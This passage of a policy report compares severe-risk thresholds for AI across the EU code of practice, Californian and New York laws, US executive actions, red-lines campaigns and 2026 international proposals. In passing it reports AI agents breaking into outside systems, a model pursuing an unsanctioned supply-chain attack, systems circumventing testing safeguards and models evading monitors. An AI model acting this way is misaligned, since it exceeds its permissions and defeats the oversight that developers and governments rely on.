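This is a clear improvement on the Seoul promises, under which nobody outside a company was entitled to a full explanation. But fixing a limit in advance only helps if the limit is a good one. A company that intends to accept a great deal of risk can write a high limit into its framework, justify it at length and then comply with it.

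Some of the code's standards also depend on what the rest of the industry does. A framework must be "state of the art", which the drafters define as going beyond best practice, and best practice is whatever developers of these models accept as the best methods. The standard therefore rises mainly when developers improve. Another clause exempts a model from the security rules if it is less capable than at least one model that people can already download. There is little point in guarding a weak model when people can download a better one, but if one company published a powerful model, others with less capable models would no longer have to guard theirs. Raman and colleagues had warned about this kind of comparison.

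### Who signed

By August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

The list includes Mistral AI and IBM, neither of which had published a safety framework by the Paris deadline. By signing, each accepted a duty to write one for any model with systemic risk. Meta refused to sign, but it had already published a framework with thresholds. Its refusal meant that the AI Office had to judge its methods against the Act alone.

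A smaller company could start from METR's (2025) sample framework, which is based mainly on the safety chapter and which anyone may copy. It includes example wording and sections for a company to fill in. METR noted that the sample might not fully follow the code and was not necessarily its ideal framework.

### What the AI Office can do about a lax tier

The AI Office cannot write a company's tiers, but it does not have to accept them, because following the code is not conclusive proof that a company has complied with the Act. If the Office thinks a company has set its biological weapons tier far too high, it can act against the resulting risk.

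It would normally begin by asking for documents. If those are not enough, it can test the model itself under Article 92 of the Act, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. If the tests raise serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to request more safeguards and to require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Office may first hold talks with the company, and the Commission can make any resulting promises binding.

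The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If the Commission restricted a model because its developer had accepted too much risk, the decision would come close to a government threshold. Other companies would learn that at least one level of capability, with one set of safeguards, was unacceptable in Europe. Over several cases the Commission could build up a set of limits, much as courts gradually define negligence. This would take time, and each limit would come only after a company had released a model that the Commission thought too dangerous.

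### The first questions to companies

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in their dealings with the Office.

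One group of requests covered safety and security, the use of independent evaluators, and how companies monitor their models after release. A second group went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but the Office called these "simple" requests. For some other AI products, according to Mondaq, a company can decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the large developers had replied.

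Discussion soon turned mainly to that summer's incidents. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached other organisations during tests. In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was building its own secure facilities for testing models so that it would not have to rely on what developers told it.

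In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the incidents as the first test of the rules. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, wrote that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents. There is reason to doubt that it did, because the Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market, and at least some of these agents were running on unreleased models in the companies' own tests.

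On 6 November the Commission sent more specific questions to both companies. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall view. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she suspected the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. She described an investigation as a possible later step, so the word "investigating" in October seems to have been premature.

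The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026). The last question matters for thresholds because a company that cannot follow a model's reasoning may struggle to show that the model is below a tier. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* also summarises an open letter in which three research and advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked for full enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories complained that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

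By late November the Commission was still gathering information, a normal pace for a regulator that had gained its powers less than four months earlier. But none of its publicly reported questions were about whether a company's thresholds were too high.

### Whether the EU has kept the pledge at home

The 28 signatories of the Seoul pledge failed to define thresholds for severe AI risk together. The EU, which signed as a single party, has come closer than any other signatory to doing so for its own territory. Its code names the dangers and requires companies to set thresholds for them and explain those thresholds to a public authority, which can overrule them.

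Even so, the code fails the first of the four tests, which requires a level of risk or a capability that governments call severe. It names four kinds of risk but does not define the words that might set a level, such as "significantly". The only thresholds it produces are those that companies write for themselves, and these do not count either.

The EU also missed the deadline. Experts were still drafting the code when leaders met in Paris in February 2025, and they finished it five months later. All 27 member states share the rules, which apply to any company that sells there, including American ones. But the 22 signatories outside the EU took no part in adopting them.

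The code does better on the fourth test, whether a model could fail, because a model can fail a measurable tier. But each developer sets its own tiers, so an identical model from another company might pass. Independent testers could agree on whether a model met its developer's tier without being able to say whether it was safe by European standards, because there are none.

The EU has created the means to enforce a severe-risk threshold but has not set one. One could argue that this was a better way to keep the Seoul pledge, because thresholds that officials wrote in 2025 might have been useless by 2026. But the amount of risk that Europeans should accept depends much less on the latest model than such thresholds do.

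### California and New York put a number on catastrophe

American states were not parties to the Seoul pledge, but they have gone further than the EU in defining the harm. California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. California's law is the most useful to examine because New York took much of the RAISE Act's final wording from it.

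SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level assistance in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
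- by evading the control of its developer or user.

These match the ministers' two examples fairly well, and "expert-level assistance" is a little more definite than "meaningfully assist". The law also sets a baseline. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in similar form, unless the source is another AI model. This serves the same purpose as OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

California has therefore fixed the size of the harm in its risk threshold but not the likelihood, which it describes only as "foreseeable and material". A one in ten chance of 51 deaths is surely material, but it is unclear whether a one in a million chance is.

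A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies and how it weighs them before release. The company must also publish a report with each new model. But unlike signatories of the EU code, it has no duty to stop if it finds the risk too high, unless its own framework requires it.

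New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. The state's attorney general could have argued in court that a company had accepted too much risk, even if the company's own framework allowed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

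| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that triggers coverage | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies that need a framework | All developers of covered models, with simpler duties for small firms | Those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Figure for harm | None | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | The same as California |
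| Who writes the thresholds | The company | The company | The company |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is covered in the EU but not in California. A company with little revenue can train a very powerful model in California without writing a framework, though it would still have to publish a report on the model and tell the state about serious incidents.

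### One model under two laws

A hypothetical Californian company with $2 billion in yearly revenue has signed the EU code. It trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to sell it in both California and the EU. In an uplift study, 15% of novices with only the internet complete a laboratory task that matters for making a dangerous pathogen, compared with 24% of those using a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The company's framework sets its biological weapons tier at double the internet-only success rate, which would be 30%. All these numbers are invented.

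In Europe, the company must notify the Commission that it has crossed the compute threshold, and confirm its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on sale. It must assess biological weapons because they are on the code's list. Its staff set a margin of five percentage points in case better prompting would have raised the result. The model would cross the line at 25%, so at 24% it passes. The company decides that no extra safeguards are needed, writes up its reasons and releases the model.

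The AI Office receives the report by the release date, or up to 15 business days later if the company has first sent a shorter version and the office agrees that it is acting in good faith. The office's scientists may find a jump from 15% to 24% alarming and think that a doubling was the wrong threshold. They can ask for more evidence and run their own tests. If they find a serious risk, the Commission can request safeguards or take the model off the market, and the company can challenge its decision in court. So the company decides first whether the risk is too high, and the Commission can decide that the company was wrong only later, when people are already using the model.

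In California, the company publishes the same framework and a report showing that the model fell below the threshold. The state's attorney general can ask whether the report is honest and whether the company followed its framework, and the answer to both is yes. SB 53 gives no Californian official the power to rule that a doubling was the wrong threshold. The company alone chose it, although anyone who reads the framework can criticise that choice in public.

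If the study had instead found a success rate of 33%, and the company had released the model without the safeguards its framework required, the company would have broken the rules in both California and the EU. The Californian penalty would be at most $1 million for each violation, which is 0.05% of the company's yearly revenue. The European penalty could be as much as $60 million, and the Commission could also order a recall.

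A month before release, the company might expect the 33% result and raise its tier to a tripling. In California it would have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. In Europe it would have to record its reasons and tell the AI Office within five business days. Neither rule forbids the change, but in Europe an official could refuse to accept the new number.

### A secret threshold in Washington

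President Trump's administration had refused to sign the Paris statement, but on 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which requires officials to set a capability threshold. It gave them 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, which breaks codes and protects government networks, must use that process to decide at what point a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

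A developer may then ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, these provisions cannot be read as creating a mandatory licence or permit. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, but the White House scrapped it in May.

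*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment. The government had already been testing some models, however. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* mentions earlier agreements that gave NIST access to major models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Those agreements did not cover every company or require officials to publish their results. The new order added an official threshold for models.

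The order does not define a capability level, but it makes a government official responsible for doing so. On that one point it goes further than the EU code or the state laws, which leave the job to companies. Like the thresholds ministers had in mind in Seoul, this one concerns what a model can do before anyone adds safeguards, but it covers only the one major danger that ministers had not listed.

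There are good reasons to keep such a threshold secret. Companies could train their models on a published hacking test, which would make the scores useless, and the questions might show foreign governments where American systems are weak. But outsiders cannot check whether a model has crossed a secret threshold. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that the largest developers had met officials at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules, and that smaller companies were unhappy with the secrecy. American officials also cannot openly share an unpublished threshold with the other 27 signatories, though they could show it to close allies.

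A developer whose model crosses the threshold does not have to add safeguards or delay its release. The government and selected partners may get early access to the model, which gives them time to fix their own systems before attackers get the same abilities. This is useful, and for cyberattacks it might matter more than a delay, but the developer can decline to cooperate.

### The White House accord

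On 29 September 2026, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

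The accord fits on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

- internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
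- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.

The signatories named three areas of danger and agreed to monitor them, but they did not define a capability level or say what a company should look for and what it should do if it finds it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they also did not choose a common auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore hire its own evaluator and decide for itself what its controls should achieve.

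An outside audit is still worth having. OpenAI's experience with its agents that summer suggests that a company can wrongly believe its controls work, and an independent evaluator has a better chance of noticing. But the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a company intends to stop its model only when the model can help an expert build a new kind of weapon, an honest auditor could report that the controls are in order even though the model is already helping novices build an existing kind.

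The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows, and asked for a proposed federal definition within 60 days. The definition was meant to settle what the government calls the technology, though it could in theory describe a level of capability. In October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be early February 2027.

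The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress enacted the current text, every large developer would have to undergo audits, but each company would still choose the level of danger at which its controls had to work.

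## Calls for red lines and the intergovernmental proposals of 2026

Scientists and campaigners have asked governments for a list of things that AI systems must never do, or that nobody may do with them, which sounds simpler than a severe-risk threshold. In September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into the systems of outside organisations, governments returned to the subject with two proposals, neither of which contained a threshold. Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission asked for an international body that could call states together when a model crossed a capability threshold, and Britain began seeking the G20's agreement on human control of AI.

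### The same danger as a threshold and as a red line

People often use "thresholds" and "red lines" interchangeably. Ilott and Leung of Britain's AI Safety Institute described the thresholds that governments were to define after Seoul as "tomorrow's red lines". Campaigners use "red lines" more strictly. Their *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, defines them as prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances".

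A government could set a severe-risk threshold for the danger that a chatbot helps somebody make a pathogen. A model might cross it if, with its refusals switched off, it doubles the share of novices who complete a key laboratory task. The developer could still sell that model after adding good enough safeguards. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's policy blog, gives a red line for a version of the same danger. Under it, developers must build systems that refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, even from users who try to get round the refusal, and that never give an unauthorised user detailed, practical assistance.

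Testers would check the threshold using a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and the red line by attacking the finished product and looking for a single failure. In OpenAI's tests, for example, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the trick requests for hacking help. Under a threshold, OpenAI could argue that its filters and account checks were good enough to deal with these, but a red line against all such help would require the filters and checks to catch every one.

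Governments that adopt red lines still have to decide where to draw them. The campaigners suggest a ban on deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". Even a chemistry textbook does this to a small degree, so someone has to define how much help is too much, as with the ministers' phrase "meaningfully assist". A post on the OECD's blog recommends first setting boundaries for what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Explaining how vaccines work is clearly acceptable, giving step-by-step instructions for making a virus spread more easily is clearly unacceptable, and helping a stranger find out why a cell culture keeps dying falls in between.

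Some red lines are easier to define than others. Testers can identify when an AI system copies itself without human approval. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define, because a system might gather extra computing power only to finish a harmless task for its user.

Bans on uses are often the clearest red lines because they depend on what people do with a system, not on how capable it is. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses, such as public social scoring, regardless of a company's safeguards.

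But some of the people who want to use AI in these ways work for governments. According to the campaigners, in early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their own companies to keep to the same limits. A treaty with such bans would require governments to restrain their own armies and police, which the Seoul pledge did not.

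### Whether developers could keep to a red line

The writers on the OECD's blog want developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross a red line. They doubt that the developers of today's large language models could do this. Nobody can reliably trace why such a model gives a particular answer, and these models learned by imitating people, who do not always behave safely. Attackers also search for the few prompts that defeat a model's refusals, so a low average failure rate offers little assurance.

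They answer that developers should then build AI differently. A nuclear operator must prove that the chance of a serious failure is extremely low before running a plant, even if it does not yet know how to design one that safe. The required level of safety should depend on what it takes to protect people, not on what developers can do.

This is a good reason not to relax a limit just because companies find it difficult. But the nuclear example limits the probability of an accident, so it is a risk threshold and not an absolute ban. If governments enforced a true red line against any help with biological weapons, and if developers cannot prove compliance, as the blog argues, most chatbots would have to come off the market. Few governments would accept this, so red lines on behaviour are harder to agree on than they first appear.

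A recent incident supports these doubts about proof. In October 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an investigation into an incident of its own. It examined why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software that other people rely on. If a model can surprise a government's specialist testers, a company will struggle to guarantee that the same thing will never happen to its customers.

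### From a scientists' statement to a global campaign

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading researchers from China, the United States and other countries, issued its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in March 2024, ten weeks before the Seoul summit. The researchers wanted governments to enforce red lines through domestic regulation and international cooperation. One red line concerned systems that can copy or improve themselves without human oversight. The Seoul ministers gave a very similar example of severe risk, but they asked at what point it would become severe, whereas the researchers wanted to rule it out.

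The scientists' statement was not binding and left enforcement to governments. But it showed that Chinese and American experts could agree on some of the dangers, shortly before China stayed out of the Seoul agreements.

On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in New York. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley helped organise it.

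More than 200 prominent people signed at the start. The campaign now lists over 300, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) and 11 former heads of state and ministers, along with more than 90 organisations. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Joseph Stiglitz, former Irish president Mary Robinson and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's AI safety legislation. Others work for companies that a red line would restrict, such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, who runs information security at Anthropic.

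No government has signed, but Chinese participation is better than in Seoul. The signatories include several senior academics at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI).

The campaigners do not endorse any particular red line, and say that scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions. They give ten examples of what a ban could cover:

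- **Uses of AI:** giving AI control over nuclear launches; weapons that kill without meaningful human control; social scoring and mass surveillance; systems that deceive people into thinking they are human; sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation aimed at children; and superhuman persuasion used to manipulate large populations.
- **Behaviours of AI systems:** uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure; help with weapons of mass destruction; self-replication or significant self-improvement without human authorisation; and systems that nobody can shut down at once if people lose control of them.

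Several of these red lines come with conditions, although the campaigners define a red line as something forbidden under any circumstances. A company could release a dangerous hacking agent if the release was controlled, and a system could copy itself if a human had authorised it. These conditional limits look more like thresholds, because the right precautions make the activity acceptable.

The campaigners also cite OpenAI's rule for the Critical level in cybersecurity as a sign that companies already apply red lines. But OpenAI's framework allowed the company to release Astra with safeguards, while a red line on the same capability would have prohibited the release.

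Within six months of its launch, the campaign had held six workshops in five countries with officials, researchers and people from AI companies. The organisers say the same six dangers came up at every one: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, mass manipulation, autonomous weapons and threats to children's safety. The first four are also the four risks named in the EU's code of practice. People who attend such workshops tend to know each other's work, so the agreement is less independent than it looks. Still, by 2026 the dispute was over how much of each danger to allow, with little disagreement about which dangers belonged on the list.

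### The deadline at the end of 2026

The campaigners urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make sure that these lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". This gave governments about 15 months for a much more ambitious task than the Seoul pledge, which had a deadline of nine months.

Even if every step of the campaign's own plan had worked, governments would only have been starting to negotiate by that deadline, when the campaigners wanted enforcement to be working. The plan begins with a group of willing countries, perhaps drawn from those already cooperating on AI through the G7, which would raise red lines at other international meetings. The UN's new scientific panel on AI would describe which red lines experts could define and verify. Governments would endorse a first set at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and the UN's Global Dialogue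 on AI Governance would produce a fuller list in Geneva that July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting treaty negotiations, or a group of ministers would launch them.

When the campaigners refer to Seoul, they write almost entirely about the companies, quoting their promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They want an international agreement to make all developers accountable to "shared thresholds", and suggested that governments use the New Delhi summit to turn the companies' promises into such thresholds. The ministers had planned something very close to this in Seoul, but the campaigners do not mention the ministers' pledge.

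One group of red-line supporters overlooked the governments' Seoul pledge. The OECD's blog does mention it, but describes it as a commitment to identify thresholds "that must not be crossed without effective mitigation". This overstates the pledge, because the ministers did not say that nobody may cross the thresholds.

### New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was the next in the series after Paris. India had signed the Seoul pledge and co-chaired the Paris summit, so it knew the work on thresholds was unfinished.

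Governments very probably did not agree on a threshold or a red line at the Delhi summit. The campaigners had hoped for an endorsement and would have had good reason to publicise one. Their account of events since the launch mentions a workshop they held during the summit, but no decision by governments. It lists the G7, the UN dialogue in Geneva and the General Assembly as the next opportunities.

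Five months after the summit, the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, wrote that global powers had agreed principles on nuclear technology but that "there are no such agreed principles between global powers on AI", according to The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026). The nuclear agreements had come only after Hiroshima, and she did not want to wait for an equivalent disaster with AI.

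Researchers at Chatham House, a British foreign affairs think tank, had considered that possibility in March. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that a crisis could produce serious international agreement if officials have prepared for one. It recommends drafting treaty frameworks in advance, with pre-agreed red lines that describe unacceptable risks, so that governments can adopt them quickly. The proposals that ministers planned in Seoul would have been useful for this. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, governments had no such agreed text ready.

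### The call from Norway and Finland

Two months later Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, persuaded a group of leaders to respond together. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), dates from 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. The signatories point out that AI systems have recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They want AI to remain under human "direction, oversight and control", and they make three requests:

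1. Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and should give qualified evaluators enough access to do their job.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

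The third request is the closest a group of governments has come to reviving the Seoul pledge. The leaders assume thresholds will exist, but do not propose any, say who should write them or mention the 2024 plan. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds.

Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting. This is mild compared with the companies' promise to stop development, but it may make thresholds easier to agree on, because governments that disagree about how much risk is acceptable might still agree on when they should talk. Koessler and colleagues had suggested similarly mild consequences for companies.

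States would need a threshold that gave them enough warning. They would have had two days to arrange a meeting before the release if the trigger had been OpenAI's final decision that Astra was Critical, and almost four weeks if it had been OpenAI's first warning in August. They would also have needed OpenAI or an evaluator to tell them, and the call leaves that to future rules.

The first 22 leaders to sign represented the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Other countries could still join. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reported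 22 countries, but that may be the number of leaders.

Nine of the first 20 countries had signed the Seoul pledge, as had the EU. The other 18 countries that had signed it were absent, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan, India and South Korea, which hosted the 2024 summit. China did not sign either. InfoCom reported that Stubb hoped both China and the United States would join later, and that he told Politico some safeguards would be in both countries' interests.

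Stubb would personally like a body within the UN system similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But he left the form open to avoid losing countries that distrust the UN. Støre thought the G7 and G20 could be more focused places to discuss the subject. The organisers decided not to ask for a pause or slowdown in AI development.

This was a practical choice for a group that wanted more signatures, but it limits what the call can achieve, because the companies that build the most advanced models are mostly in countries that have not signed. The red-lines campaigners point out that medium-sized countries produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 without the largest military powers. But countries that joined that treaty gave up their own mines, while most signatories of the September call have no frontier AI developers to restrain and would have to rely on their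 influence as customers. The EU is in a stronger position than most because it can already take a model off its market.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, disagreed with the leaders' approach. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carry on as before. He would rather the EU and the American government enforced existing laws, including those against computer hacking, and threatened executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. Enforcement would probably change behaviour sooner, but hacking laws only help after a model has broken into something, and they do not define how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

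### American resistance and talks with China

American officials had already rejected the kind of institution that the September signatories wanted. A few days after the red-lines campaign began in 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

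The administration also offered other governments an alternative. In September 2026 it hosted a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, where Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that all members had endorsed the Carolina Principles. These are non-binding guidelines that favour separate rules for each sector. According to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, they also advise countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI and to consider the cost of delaying new products. The article mentions no capability or level of risk at which governments should act.

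Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, attended the meeting and explained the thinking behind this approach, advising governments to "regulate practical and actual harm, and not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm". Severe-risk thresholds are for harm that has not happened yet, so a government that followed his advice would have no reason to set one.

The same month, Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye backed both the Carolina Principles and the call from Norway and Finland. They could argue the two are compatible, because a country can decide against a new national regulator and still support an international standards body. But such a body probably could not verify anything unless someone in each country was responsible for frontier models.

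The United States was more willing to talk to China directly. Senior officials from both countries met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Axios reported on 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, that the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

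If an AI agent from one country attacked a hospital in the other, an incident channel would give officials a way to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But the announced terms did not include a threshold, so each side would decide for itself whether an event was serious enough to mention. If the two governments ever agreed on a threshold, it would cover most of the companies that build frontier models, but the other 26 countries that signed the Seoul pledge, and the EU, would have had no say in it.

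China is also building its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In July 2026 Xi promoted the new body and promised to use it to work with countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) quotes him as wanting AI to be "a symphony of international cooperation", not a solo performance by one country. This cooperation is closer to the broad agenda of the Paris summit than to the work on weapons and loss of control that ministers planned in Seoul.

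### The Manchester Compact

Britain did not sign the September call, but on 22 September Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, made a more ambitious promise to the General Assembly. Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for safe AI development, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) noted Britain's absence from the call but said it could still help other middle powers work together. Britain may have stayed out because the United States had not signed the call and Britain hopes to bring it into an agreement.

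Burnham gave more detail on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He wants G20 leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit there on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four principles:

- people should stay in control of AI systems, and be able to identify problems and intervene;
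- developers should be open about risks and report incidents;
- independent experts should be able to assess how well companies manage the risks;
- AI should benefit the public, for example in science and medicine.

The first principle concerns one of the two dangers that ministers named in Seoul, a model that escapes human oversight. The second and third would help anyone enforcing a threshold. But none of the four describes a capability or a level of risk at which a developer must act. A threshold for control might set a limit on how often a model may evade its monitors in tests before the developer has to stop using it for a particular kind of work. Without one, a company could claim that people were in control of a model that evaded its monitors one time in 20.

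Burnham supported his case with a letter in which AISI said that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham also cited a cyberattack that had just forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take some services offline, and said the attackers had used AI tools.

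AISI's warning is a strong argument for governments to decide in advance what to do when a model passes a certain point, because they would have less time to decide afterwards. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act. A deal in Manchester would come three and a half years after the Seoul pledge and 33 months after the deadline ministers had hoped to meet.

Only Britain had put its name to the compact by early December. If the whole G20 signed, however, it would include both the United States and China, which neither the Seoul pledge nor the September call managed. The initiatives compare as follows:

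| Initiative | Does it contain a threshold? | Who would set one? | Who supports it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (September 2025) | No. The campaigners give examples of bans but endorse none | Governments, advised by scientists | More than 300 people and 90 organisations, but no government |
| Carolina Principles (September 2026) | None reported | Nobody, though each country could act sector by sector | Ministers of all G20 members |
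| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | No, but the signatories expect thresholds to exist | Possibly a new international institution | 20 countries and the European Commission at the start |
| US-China dialogue (September 2026) | None reported | The two governments, if they chose to | The United States and China |
| Manchester Compact (proposed for November 2027) | Not in its four principles | Possibly the G20, using British technical standards | Britain |

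### British standards and the Florida summit

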